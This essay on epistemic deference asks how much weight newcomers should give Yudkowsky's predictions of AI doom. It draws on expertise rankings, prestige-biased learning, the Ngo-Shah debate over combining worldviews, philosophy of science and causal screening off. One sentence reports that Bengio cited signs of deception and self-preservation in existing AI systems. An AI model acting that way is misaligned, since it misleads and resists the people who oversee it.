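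Yudkowsky fits the ranking badly. He has no doctorate or other usual credentials, and Garfinkel thought that some people dismissed him too readily for that reason. His training would put him at the bottom, but he could be near the top if judged by whether he opened a major new line of research. Anderson designed her ranking for established sciences, where people normally have to pass through the middle levels to reach the highest. In a young field whose members mostly learned from its founder, their recognition of him as a leader is weaker evidence than it would be in an established field such as organic chemistry.

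### Copying the people whom others admire

Anderson was advising people on whom to believe, whereas the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White tried to explain why people already pay so much attention to prestigious individuals. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), they argued that this tendency evolved because it helps people learn useful skills from others.

A young hunter who wants to improve could find out who brings home the most meat and imitate that person. Researchers call this success-based copying. It needs good information about results, and hunting returns vary so much from day to day that the learner might have to keep count for months. Prestige-based copying is quicker. The learner imitates the person whom others watch, listen to and treat with respect. The others have presumably spent years finding out who is good, and a newcomer can use what they learned.

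In Henrich and Gil-White's account, learners offer skilled people deference and small favours partly in exchange for access to them, and everyone else can see who receives this attention. They distinguished this deference from the kind people show a bully out of fear, which is no sign of skill. They also argued that because learners often can't tell which of a successful person's habits cause the success, they tend to copy a wide range of them. This helps to explain why people ask famous physicists about politics, and it is a reason for caution when a thinker admired for one kind of work gives an opinion on another.

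Experiments have confirmed that people use the shortcut. In *Prestige-biased Cultural Learning*, Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed preschool children videos in which bystanders watched one adult and ignored another. The odds that the children would imitate the watched adult were more than twice the odds that they would imitate the ignored one. When the bystanders had watched her use objects, the children copied how she used them but not her taste in food, so they didn't treat attention as a sign of general wisdom.

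Adults seem to prefer direct evidence of success when they can get it. In *The Emergence and Adaptive Use of Prestige in an Online Social Learning Task*, Brand and colleagues (2020) had groups answer quiz questions and let participants copy one another. Participants tended to use others' scores to decide whom to copy when they could see them. They used the number of times others had been copied mainly when scores were unavailable and that number was a useful guide to success. A review by Jiménez and Mesoudi, *Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (2019), found mixed evidence on whether prestigious people are reliably more skilled and on how strongly prestige affects learning outside simple tasks.

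This research partly supports the commenters' view. Following influential people can be sensible for a newcomer with no better information, provided that the people who gave them their influence had some way of detecting skill. Hunters can judge each other's skill because they eventually see who brings home meat. But nobody can observe which AI researcher has correctly estimated the chance of human extinction, so a reputation for good estimates may never be tested in a comparable way.

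One of Garfinkel's readers complained that many people in the community averaged others' conclusions using signals such as seniority and karma (a score based on forum users' votes), and thought that many of these signals were no longer good guides to the truth. Another, who was new to the subject, had wondered why so few people challenged predictions of imminent doom, and had assumed that they were deferring to Yudkowsky because they revered him for starting the field. A newcomer who takes that silence for agreement is using prestige as a shortcut without knowing how anyone earned it.

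### When the leaders disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun present the greatest difficulty for using influence as a guide, because they disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. By Anderson's criteria, all three are plainly leaders, and on almost identical grounds.

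Hinton told CBS News in April 2025 that he put the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans at 10 to 20%. That June, Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero to develop safer AI, citing signs of deception and self-preservation in existing systems. In October 2025 both men signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. LeCun had told the *Wall Street Journal* a year earlier that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S.".

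LeCun's position is less dismissive than that remark suggests. In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of his long-standing recommendation to design systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. Both men evidently thought the design of a powerful system would matter a great deal, but they differed over how hard it would be to get the design right.

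Someone who defers to the most influential experts can't follow all three. Counting votes would favour Hinton and Bengio, but a two-to-one majority among close colleagues is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. The award also doesn't show which of them is the best forecaster. It recognised their success in making neural networks work, and someone can excel at that without being good at predicting how society will use them.

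Anderson could reply that leadership can raise the weight of a person's testimony without settling a dispute between leaders. Her ranking was meant to help people decide how much weight to give each expert, and she treated agreement among experts as a separate matter. Suppose that a leader's opinion multiplies the odds of a claim by 3 and an ordinary researcher's by 1.2, and that they all reached their opinions independently. Two leaders who disagree cancel each other out, because 3 × 1/3 = 1. Six ordinary researchers on one side would then move the odds about as far as one leader would, since 1.2⁶ is roughly 3.

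The leaders' opinions still carry information when they conflict. Hinton's and Bengio's statements show that some people who understand neural networks worry about human extinction, and LeCun's show that someone can understand them without sharing that worry. A newcomer can reasonably conclude that the risk deserves serious study. To estimate how likely extinction is, they would need to look at the arguments, or at how well each man has predicted the behaviour of AI in the past.

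## The view that original thinkers should guide attention and action, not probabilities

Richard Ngo agreed with Garfinkel that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that some people deferred to him too much, but he thought most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views significantly more weight than they did. These opinions were compatible because Ngo saw deference mainly as a way to decide which ideas to examine and what to do, and much less as a way to arrive at probabilities. He developed this view in a long exchange with Rohin Shah in the comments on Garfinkel's post.

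### Why a few people deserve so much attention

Ngo believed that a very small number of people produce most of the good new ideas, a pattern he called heavy-tailed. Book sales are heavy-tailed too, and a bestselling novelist may sell thousands of times as many copies as a typical one. If ideas resemble book sales, a newcomer who listens equally to every intelligent person in a field will spend nearly all their time on people with little new to say.

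He thought hindsight makes people underestimate this. Once someone has stated an argument clearly, it seems like something anyone could have thought of. Few readers ask how they would have done starting from a blank page, or how many foolish things they would have written along the way. For the same reason, he was willing to excuse a mixed record in anyone who makes large claims in a new field. Whether original thinkers must err more often is an empirical question, and Ngo offered no data on it.

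Ngo also thought that people who compare track records often compare two different kinds of probability. Suppose a doctor reads a patient's tests and thinks there is an 80% chance of a rare disease, but three colleagues disagree, so she tells the patient 40%. The 80% is her personal credence, and the 40% is what he called her all-things-considered credence. People who report the second kind will tend to look better calibrated. But if everyone defers to them, people end up deferring to others who are themselves deferring, while critics pick out the mistakes of anyone who thinks originally in public.

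This complaint about how people compare records is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use Yudkowsky's number. The patient needs the 40%. If Yudkowsky's estimate of doom leaves out what other informed people think, readers have a good reason not to adopt it as it stands.

Garfinkel distinguished innovative thinkers from people whose credences deserve unusual weight. Ngo replied that Garfinkel was assuming there are a few well-defined questions and that people only need more accurate answers to them. Someone choosing a career or a research topic faces many questions, including some they have never thought of, and cannot get the rest from an expert's probabilities on two or three claims.

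Probabilities can be hard to use without the reasoning behind them. An engineer might give each of two bridges a 5% chance of collapsing. The chance that both collapse is 0.25% if the risks are independent, but close to 5% if the bridges share a design flaw. A town that needs at least one bridge has to know why the engineer is worried. Ngo concluded that people should care most about whether an expert has identified the right considerations.

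### When people have to decide now

Shah thought this was a researcher's view of deference. Someone whose job is to have new ideas mostly needs to know which arguments to take seriously, but a funder deciding whether to move nearly all biosecurity money to AI needs the probabilities.

Ngo doubted that many decisions were both that simple and that sensitive to the numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in his biggest claims but should be 45% confident. That would badly damage his accuracy score, and a reader who weighted people by accuracy might trust him less than a typical effective altruist. But Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision in a field as uncertain as AI alignment. Another commenter objected that such factors are crucial where every option could do serious harm, as in nuclear policy, where every strategy might make war more likely or worse. Ngo said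 he hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but that in alignment, altruists should avoid projects whose expected benefits are less than twice their expected harms.

Shah replied that he and Yudkowsky often differed by far more than a factor of two. Biosecurity work that aims to prevent human extinction matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, the work matters in one case in 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, its value falls by less than a factor of two.

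Shah got the 99.99% figure secondhand and acknowledged that it might be wrong. Another commenter suggested 95%. At that figure, the work would matter in one case in 20, and its value would be a tenth of what it would be at 50%. This gap is much smaller than Shah's, but it could still determine where most of a budget goes.

Ngo answered that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also adopt his estimate of how much money can reduce it, which Ngo took to be very low. Suppose a biosecurity grant removes a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. If AI doom is 99.99% likely, that grant adds only one in a million to humanity's overall chance of survival, so an AI grant has to add more than that to be the better choice. If doom is 50% likely, the AI grant has to add more than half a percentage point. Comparing the grants therefore requires both estimates, as Ngo said. Shah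 thought plenty was worth funding even on Yudkowsky's outlook, such as paying the relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously engaging with the arguments.

### Ngo's calculation

Shah also gave the example of a hypothetical organisation that would work on Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Shah guessed, from remarks he had heard secondhand, that Yudkowsky would think it about a thousand times as important as all other alignment work. Shah himself thought it ten to a hundred times less important than that work.

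Ngo called these numbers "pretty wild" and offered a different calculation. He assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are correct. Yudkowsky might put the chance of that at 90%, while Ngo put it at 10%. Someone who deferred entirely to Yudkowsky would therefore value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who deferred entirely to Ngo.

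In practice, Ngo said, nobody in the argument was proposing to defer entirely to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel wanted to give him no more weight than other researchers. Ngo wanted to halve his confidence and then give the corrected version about 30% of the weight. If every other researcher shares Ngo's 10%, the two proposals give:

- no special weight for Yudkowsky: 0.1
- 30% weight for a corrected Yudkowsky: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

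The organisation looks about twice as valuable under Ngo's proposal as under Garfinkel's, which Ngo considered a small difference.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. He imagined comparing a deworming programme with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. If one person thinks there is a 70% chance that deworming's supporters are right and another thinks 50%, their estimates of deworming's value could still differ by more than a factor of 1.4. The method he criticised would also imply that hardly any action could be more than ten times as valuable as one that a critic preferred.

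Shah was right about this. The 0.1 and 0.205 are probabilities that Yudkowsky's claims are correct. They give the organisation's relative value only if everyone agrees on what it would achieve if he is correct, and that it would achieve nothing if he is wrong. Shah and Yudkowsky plainly disagreed about what it would achieve. The calculation also leaves out other uses of the money, which a funder has to compare with the organisation.

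Ngo's defence was that he wanted to work out a plan from each person's view and then find a compromise between the plans, instead of averaging people's estimates of value.

### Combining plans instead of beliefs

Ngo set out this idea more fully in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He used "worldview" to mean anything that yields opinions on many subjects, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's perspective. He was concerned with cases where people lack the time or understanding to merge two clashing worldviews, rather than cases where they can easily absorb a correction, as when a friend has just looked up a statistic.

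People usually estimate how accurate each worldview is, average the credences and act on the result. Ngo illustrates how this fails with a student considering an application to MIT. One adviser thinks she will probably get in and probably regret going. Another thinks she will probably be rejected but would love it there. Suppose the first adviser gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance that she would be happy there, and the second gives the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance that she gets in and is happy at 9%. If she averages their estimates for each question separately, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for happiness, and so 25% for both together, which is higher than either adviser's estimate. If she instead asks them what to do, both will tell her not to put much effort into the application.

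Ngo instead proposes that a person estimate how useful each worldview's advice is and give that worldview a corresponding share of influence, mostly over the decisions that matter most to the people who hold it. A foundation that gives Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of 20% could spend a fifth of its budget on the projects he would choose, even if nobody there believes that doom is 99% likely. In the thread, Ngo put his own credence in that worldview at perhaps 15 or 20%.

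Budgets are easy to divide, but a laboratory can't both publish a result and keep it secret. Ngo conceded that some plans don't allow compromise, but thought this happened mostly in simplified examples, because real decisions usually offer many options.

A commenter on the essay objected that Ngo treated worldviews as black boxes. The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so people can usually combine them piece by piece, and that where two conflict, people should ask when and why each one works. Ngo agreed that this was better when people could manage it. He thought it was hard with broad outlooks, such as those of an environmentalist and a neoliberal who each know little of the other's subject but are sure the details will prove them right. By the end, the commenter suspected that they mostly agreed.

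Shah accepted that dividing resources between advisers was reasonable, and that most of his calculations no longer made sense if people did it. But the weights still mattered, because cutting an adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources, and Garfinkel's post was an argument about what Yudkowsky's weight should be. Ngo replied that raising that weight from 10% to 20% would change little in alignment, because the field didn't know how to use more money. Shah pointed out that people are a resource too. If the share of newcomers who train in Yudkowsky's approach rises from a tenth to a fifth, twice as many people will work on the problems he considers important.

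### Judging advisers by their advice

Ngo's theory gives people a reason to look again at a thinker's effects. He illustrated it with an imaginary version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts very early that computing power will drive progress in AI, but does so because he thinks the future is predetermined. His forecasts would be excellent, but he might have no idea which actions make a difference. Ngo therefore proposed weighting advisers by how well their past recommendations would have worked out for someone in the reader's position.

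Shah thought there was a simpler remedy. People could still weight Kurzweil by his beliefs, and his weight would have no effect because he has no preference between the plans. Ngo replied that if Kurzweil came to think one plan very slightly better, his whole weight would suddenly count in its favor.

The impact that Ngo wanted to measure differs from influence, because an adviser whom everybody ignored can still have given advice that would have worked. Robin Hanson might do well by this standard, even though policymakers never adopted his proposals. Influence helps people judge advice mainly because they can see what happened when someone took it, instead of having to guess.

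Ngo also thought that good advice often doesn't require precise probabilities. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within ten years will probably recommend working on it, and so will someone who gives it 90%. In his essay he added that a worldview built on disbelieving extreme claims will usually be right, but following it could do more harm than good because the rare extreme claim that is true may offer the best opportunity. He wanted people to reward predictions that were new and right in direction much more than precisely calibrated ones.

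Nobody can see an adviser's future effects, so Shah suggested comparing the available signs by how easy they are to judge and how closely they correlate with future impact. He and Ngo gave rough scores out of ten, based on their personal impressions.

| Sign | Ease of judging (Shah) | Correlation with future impact (Shah) | Correlation with future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibrated credences, 3 for beliefs that are right in direction |
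| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How past policies would have worked out | 1 | 7 | No score given |

Ngo would lower his score for calibration to 1 once he knew whether a person's beliefs were right in direction. He argued that top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field very well. He also argued that people who want to change the world have reasons to sound confident, such as recruiting others. Shah agreed that people shouldn't choose advisers by calculating a Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's probabilities and the outcomes. He meant judging beliefs by how reasonable they looked overall, given what other people thought at the time.

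They differed more over coherence. Ngo thought that the largest impacts often come from people with strong, coherent views, and that events soon show when such views are wrong. Shah thought coherence might deserve a 7 in the general population, but that it hardly distinguishes experts from one another because nearly all are coherent. Ngo answered that experts are coherent only on conventional questions. He recalled an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen, relying on personal intuitions, named banning alcohol as the most valuable cause.

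Ngo and Shah never settled how hard it is to judge past policies. Ngo thought it was fairly easy in Yudkowsky's case, since the main effect was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, which both men considered good. Shah agreed that the overall effect was probably positive. But several machine-learning researchers had told him they dismissed "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and he wondered whether forceful rhetoric had led people to work on the wrong problems.

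The result of Ngo's test also depends on which recommendations count. Yudkowsky advised people to work on alignment, but only after his institute had abandoned its original plan to build a superintelligent AI. An admirer and a critic could reach opposite verdicts by starting the record in different years.

### What a field gains from people who disagree

Philosophers of science have given separate reasons to value thinkers who pursue unlikely ideas. In a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if its members don't all work on the most promising approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred chemists have a 70% chance of solving a problem if they all use the leading method. If twenty of them switch to a rival method, the leading method's chance falls to 68%, but the rival has a 25% chance. If the two chances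 are independent, the community's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.32 × 0.75, or 76%.

The twenty chemists need not think their method is the better one. They may hope for credit, which they would share with fewer colleagues if they succeeded. Each would have roughly a 1.25% chance of being the one who solves the problem, compared with 0.7% if everyone had stayed with the leading method. An outsider would therefore be wrong to treat their choice of method as a forecast.

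The history of stomach ulcers shows how a community can lose this variety. Several nineteenth-century researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory and concentrated on stomach acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and was eventually fined. In 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria were the main cause.

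The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this episode to motivate a computer model. His simulated scientists chose between two methods with success rates of 50% and 49.9%, and each always used whichever seemed better. In every round they tried their method a thousand times, saw colleagues' results and revised their beliefs. When their initial beliefs were weak, communities in which everyone saw all the results did worse than those in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. A well-connected community could abandon the better method after an unlucky early run, and then nobody would collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

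Stubbornness could prevent this. A scientist who starts as though she had seen four successes and four failures, and then sees eight successes in twelve trials, moves from 50% to 12/20, or 60%. One who starts as though he had seen fifty of each moves only to 58/112, or about 52%. When Zollman gave his scientists very strong initial beliefs, some were likely to keep using a method despite poor early results, and the fully connected communities became the most reliable. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable only while it is temporary. The detailed results of such models depend heavily on their settings, but many of the models support this general finding.

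Other methods may also give communities the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. *Let's not agree to disagree* reports a further model and argues that such methods can secure at least part of the variety that stubbornness provides. It also holds that stubbornness, even when useful, involves some willingness to change one's mind. This matters for anyone who defends a pioneer's certainty as a service to the field, since a pioneer who is 99% certain has little room left to respond to evidence.

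Neither Kitcher nor Zollman showed that a person who defends an unpopular theory is likely to be right. People remember the ulcer story because the minority won, and they rarely retell the stories of those who defended a bad theory for thirty years. On the evidence available in 1960, a patient should probably have believed that acid caused ulcers. It might still have been wise for the patient to try antibiotics, because they could have cured the disease, even though that seemed unlikely. Here the unpopular theory should have guided action more than belief, much as Ngo recommended. But the patient would still have needed some idea of how unlikely a cure was, as Shah insisted, to decide whether the treatment was worth the trouble.

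### Conclusions that scientists need not believe

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, go further than Kitcher and Zollman. They argue that a scientist may properly publish a conclusion even if it is false, the total evidence doesn't support it, and she doesn't believe it.

Their main historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of pairs of oppositely charged particles. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Charles Barkla's experiments supported that theory. Bragg knew this evidence well. In a private letter of 1910 he described his theory as "the best model to be devised at present" and said he had no right to claim more. In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which ruled his theory out.

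Dang and Bright think Bragg behaved properly. His papers prompted a lot of research, and both he and Barkla later won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays. They had reached opposite conclusions partly because Bragg used higher-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles. Because both men had published, physicists learned that the way they produced X-rays affected the energy of the rays.

Dang and Bright generalise from this case. When scientists divide the work, they will often publish conclusions that can't all be true, so truth can't be a condition of publishing. Scientists who know how often new findings on hard questions fail may also be unable to justify their own conclusions on the total evidence. If the rules required them to believe their conclusions anyway, they would have to ignore those failures or imagine that they were exceptions. Dang and Bright propose a weaker rule, that a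 published conclusion should be one the scientist would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to consult.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson make a related argument in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that accuracy, as standard scoring rules measure it, can't be the only thing that makes beliefs valuable. An invented case shows how a score can worsen as understanding improves. An astronomer gives a 45% chance that planets move in circles, 45% that they move in ellipses, and 10% to the truth, that they move in ellipses slightly distorted by other planets. New observations rule out circles, and she raises ellipses to 90%. She now understands the orbits better, but her Brier score worsens from about 0.41 to 0.54 because the confidence she had split between two false theories is now all in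 one.

These arguments support Ngo's claim that a thinker's contribution to a field is more than the accuracy of their probabilities, but they don't show that outsiders should adopt the thinker's conclusions. Dang and Bright apply their rule only to what scientists tell other scientists. They hold statements to the public and policymakers, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to a different standard, and warn that confusing the two can lead to disastrous misunderstandings.

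Yudkowsky's readers can easily confuse a reason to investigate his views with a reason to believe them, because he publishes for researchers and newcomers in the same places. A physicist who read Bragg in 1908 knew the rival theory and could discount his enthusiasm. Someone who first learns about AI risk from "Death with Dignity" may not know of any rival view. Unlike Bragg, Yudkowsky also appears to believe what he publishes. He may help the field by defending near-certain doom as forcefully as he can, because other researchers then have to find the flaws in his case. But that gives a newcomer no reason to be as confident of doom as he is.

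Confusing what helps a field with what outsiders should act on can have serious consequences. Around 2000 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, took seriously a small group of scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed providing effective drugs. Someone can think dissent is good for science and still think Mbeki should have listened to mainstream scientists. The ulcer patient who tried antibiotics risked little if the unpopular theory was wrong, but Mbeki risked the lives of people who needed the drugs.

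## What influence adds once the beliefs are known

Garfinkel said that a thinker's influence on the world is no reason in itself to defer to them, while a commenter who disagreed with him said that influence is evidence of good judgement. Both claims can be true, because influence can be a sign of good judgement without itself justifying deference. People still dispute how much someone who already knows what the thinker believed can learn from their influence, and the answer depends on how that influence came about.

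### From judgement to influence

A diagram can show the causes, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The thinker's judgement, meaning the ability to tell which problems matter, is at the top. One arrow runs from judgement to the thinker's beliefs, and both judgement and beliefs have arrows to the thinker's choice of which ideas to publish, repeat and build a career on. Judgement needs its own arrow to this choice because two people who write down the same beliefs may act on them very differently.

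Influence is at the bottom of the diagram, with arrows from the thinker's choice of which ideas to promote, rhetorical skill, timing, luck and the verdict of readers who check the ideas. Those readers respond to what the thinker wrote, so an arrow also runs from the thinker's beliefs to the readers' verdict. No arrows run from judgement to skill, timing or luck, which is a slight simplification because clear thinking probably helps people write clearly.

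Someone who hears that a thinker is influential has to reason backwards from the influence to its causes. Influence is evidence of good judgement only if it tends to result from good judgement.

### Screening off

One fact screens off another when, once somebody knows the first, the second tells them nothing more about the matter in question. In symbols, C screens off A from E if

P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

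where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term in a book that came out in 1956. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change the figure, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

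Screening off also occurs when two things share a cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and causes a storm. A dropping barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure.

A thinker's influence and the accuracy of their next opinion both depend partly on their judgement. Anyone who could observe that judgement directly could ignore the influence. But nobody can, and a record of the thinker's beliefs is also only indirect evidence of it. Two pieces of indirect evidence are better than one, provided they aren't wrong for the same reasons, so influence still adds something once the beliefs are known. It adds little if the record is long and clear, because evidence that doubles the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but raises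 a probability of 95% only to about 97%.

### Seeing and doing

In *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2012) uses another sprinkler example to distinguish observing something from causing it. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and rain is therefore less likely, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season, and rain is as likely as before. Pearl calls this the difference between seeing and doing, and calls doing an intervention. To represent an intervention in a diagram, he removes every arrow leading into whatever someone has set, because its usual causes no longer determine it.

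Garfinkel's magnetic storm is a causal intervention. His story stipulates that Yudkowsky has no influence and that the storm puts the ideas into readers' heads, so neither fact depends on which ideas Yudkowsky chose to press, how well he wrote or whether anyone approved. We therefore can't infer anything about his judgement from his lack of influence, and Garfinkel was right that it wouldn't count against him.

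The same would be true of almost any clue, however good. Pushing a barometer's needle down won't cause a storm, but that gives sailors no reason to ignore barometers. Outside the thought experiment, nobody has interfered with Yudkowsky's influence, so it can still be evidence of what produced it.

For the story to work, the failure to publish also has to be an intervention, meaning that its cause is unrelated to Yudkowsky's opinions, such as an internet connection that failed for twenty years. Garfinkel doesn't say why the essays stayed private. If Yudkowsky had kept them back because he had decided that AI risk was unimportant, that would be evidence about his judgement that readers would be right to consider.

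### An invented example

A hypothetical newcomer wants to know whether a thinker is good at judging which topics matter. She has read everything the thinker wrote, including the claim that one neglected topic matters more than any other, and she still thinks a yes and a no are equally likely. As far as she can tell, the thinker could be any of 200 people whose writings seem equally good, 100 of whom are good judges of importance. All the numbers here are invented.

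She then learns that the thinker devoted a career to the topic. If 60% of the good judges and 30% of the others would do this, the likelihood ratio is 2. She also learns that the thinker became influential. The table gives two versions of this last step, and both count only thinkers who devoted their careers to the topic. In the first, style and luck make a third of each group influential, so the ratio is 1. In the second, thinkers become influential only if readers who have independently checked their ideas approve of them. 40% of the good judges and 20% of the others become influential this way, so the ratio is 2.

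| What the newcomer knows | Good judges who fit | Others who fit | Chance of good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written beliefs | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The beliefs and the career | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| The beliefs, the career and influence due to style and luck | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| The beliefs, the career and influence due to independent checking | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| The written beliefs, in the storm case | 100 | 100 | 50% |

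In the storm case she has only the beliefs. She sees no career and no verdict from readers, so she stays at 50%.

In practice she will seldom know how the influence arose. Suppose that either approval from independent readers or a gift for prose is enough to make a thinker influential. The approval rates are still 40% and 20%, and 30% of each group have the gift. Then 58% of the good judges who devoted their careers to the topic become influential (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), as do 44% of the others (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so learning of the influence raises her confidence that the thinker is a good judge from 67% to 72.5%.

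If she learns that the thinker is a gifted writer, she should return to 67%, since the prose would have won a following anyway. If the thinker writes badly, she should go up to 80%, because only the approval of independent readers can explain the influence. Pearl calls this pattern explaining away. When the pavement is slippery and the sprinkler turns out to be off, rain becomes a more likely explanation. A large following is therefore better evidence of judgement when the author writes badly. People who admire Yudkowsky's essays for expressing familiar ideas well are identifying a cause of his influence that has little to do with whether he is right about AI.

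### What the storm takes away

The 50% in the example already includes the thinker's written claim that the topic is important, so the storm removes only the evidence that the thinker acted on that belief. How much she loses depends on who acts on such beliefs. A ratio of 2 assumes that people with good judgement are twice as likely as cranks to spend their careers on the topic they call most important. But cranks also spend their careers on their topics, and if they do so just as often, the ratio is 1 and she has lost no evidence.

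Even after the storm in Garfinkel's story, some evidence of Yudkowsky's commitment remains. He still writes everything he wrote in real life, many hundreds of thousands of words by 2022. Few people write that much about something they consider trivial, and whoever finds the manuscripts can see how long they are.

The readers' approval stops counting as evidence only if the storm prevents them from judging the essays for themselves. If they can still judge, their approval would take the newcomer from 50% to 67% in the example, even without counting the career.

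A storm that simply convinced people would resemble a pill described by the philosopher Roger White. The pill gives whoever takes it a belief on some question, with an even chance that the belief is true. White thought that if the same evidence could make opposite conclusions rational, weighing it would be no better than taking the pill. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, rejects the comparison because someone who has weighed evidence has reasons, can defend the belief against challenges and knows when to give it up. People convinced by the storm have none of these advantages, so the number who agree shows only how large the storm was.

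When people assess the implanted essays, their approval counts in Yudkowsky's favour even though he has had no influence on them. The evidence therefore comes from the readers' verdict, not from his having brought them the ideas. Garfinkel is right that influence is not in itself a reason to defer. But his test can still count the verdict, because the considered approval of capable readers is evidence of how well justified Yudkowsky's beliefs were. The commenter is right that anyone who disregards that approval along with the influence loses useful evidence.

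### When a reader can judge the arguments

The step to 80% in the example is puzzling because the independent readers reached their verdict by reading the thinker's work, which the newcomer has also read. If they approve only because of what is on the page, it's hard to see how she could learn anything new from their approval.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* gives half of the answer. Yudkowsky imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. With only their word to go on, a listener named Arthur gives Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. Arthur then asks both for a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur can follow them, Barry's fame now gives his claim at most a minor advantage over Charles's.

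Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist, so someone who already has the arguments learns little more from the belief. Similarly, a newcomer who could see everything in the thinker's work that the other readers saw would learn nothing from their approval, and would stay at 67%. Counting both the quality of the work and the approval it earned would mean counting the same evidence twice.

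Yudkowsky thought the weight of authority never drops to zero. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. The first person to comment on his essay added that the arguments people state are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

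The risk of extinction from AI is more like global warming than a claim about rocks, because the arguments are long, draw on several disciplines, and can't be settled with a calculation. Many years later another commenter observed that audiences often believe they can follow a technical dispute when they can't, and that popular cranks benefit because they explain themselves better than most experts. Someone who has read a lot of Yudkowsky and feels able to dispense with authority may be making the same mistake.

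### Checking one's own reading

The other half of the answer is that newcomers make mistakes. Philosophers use the term higher-order evidence for evidence about how well a person has reasoned, rather than about the subject itself. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of two friends who always split a restaurant bill and work out the shares in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and feels quite sure of it, but the other says $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become about equally confident in the two answers, although neither friend has learned anything new about the bill.

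Christensen also describes a case where Alice and Ben have the same evidence, and Alice tells Ben what she has concluded from it. Ben can give her belief some weight, because it is a check on whether he has read the evidence correctly, but Alice can't treat it as a further reason for her conclusion. Similarly, a newcomer can learn something from the approval of people who have read the same essays. Yudkowsky could learn from their approval too, but he can't count his own conviction as a further reason for what he believes.

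The value of a second opinion depends on how often the person receiving it is wrong. Suppose a specialist and a beginner consider the same argument, starting from even odds that its conclusion is true. The specialist judges such arguments correctly 99% of the time, and the beginner does so 60% of the time. Both decide that the conclusion is true, then learn that an independent reader, who is right 75% of the time, has decided that it is false. This divides each person's odds that the conclusion is true by 3. The specialist's confidence falls from 99% to about 97%, while the beginner's falls from 60% to 33%, so the beginner ought to change sides.

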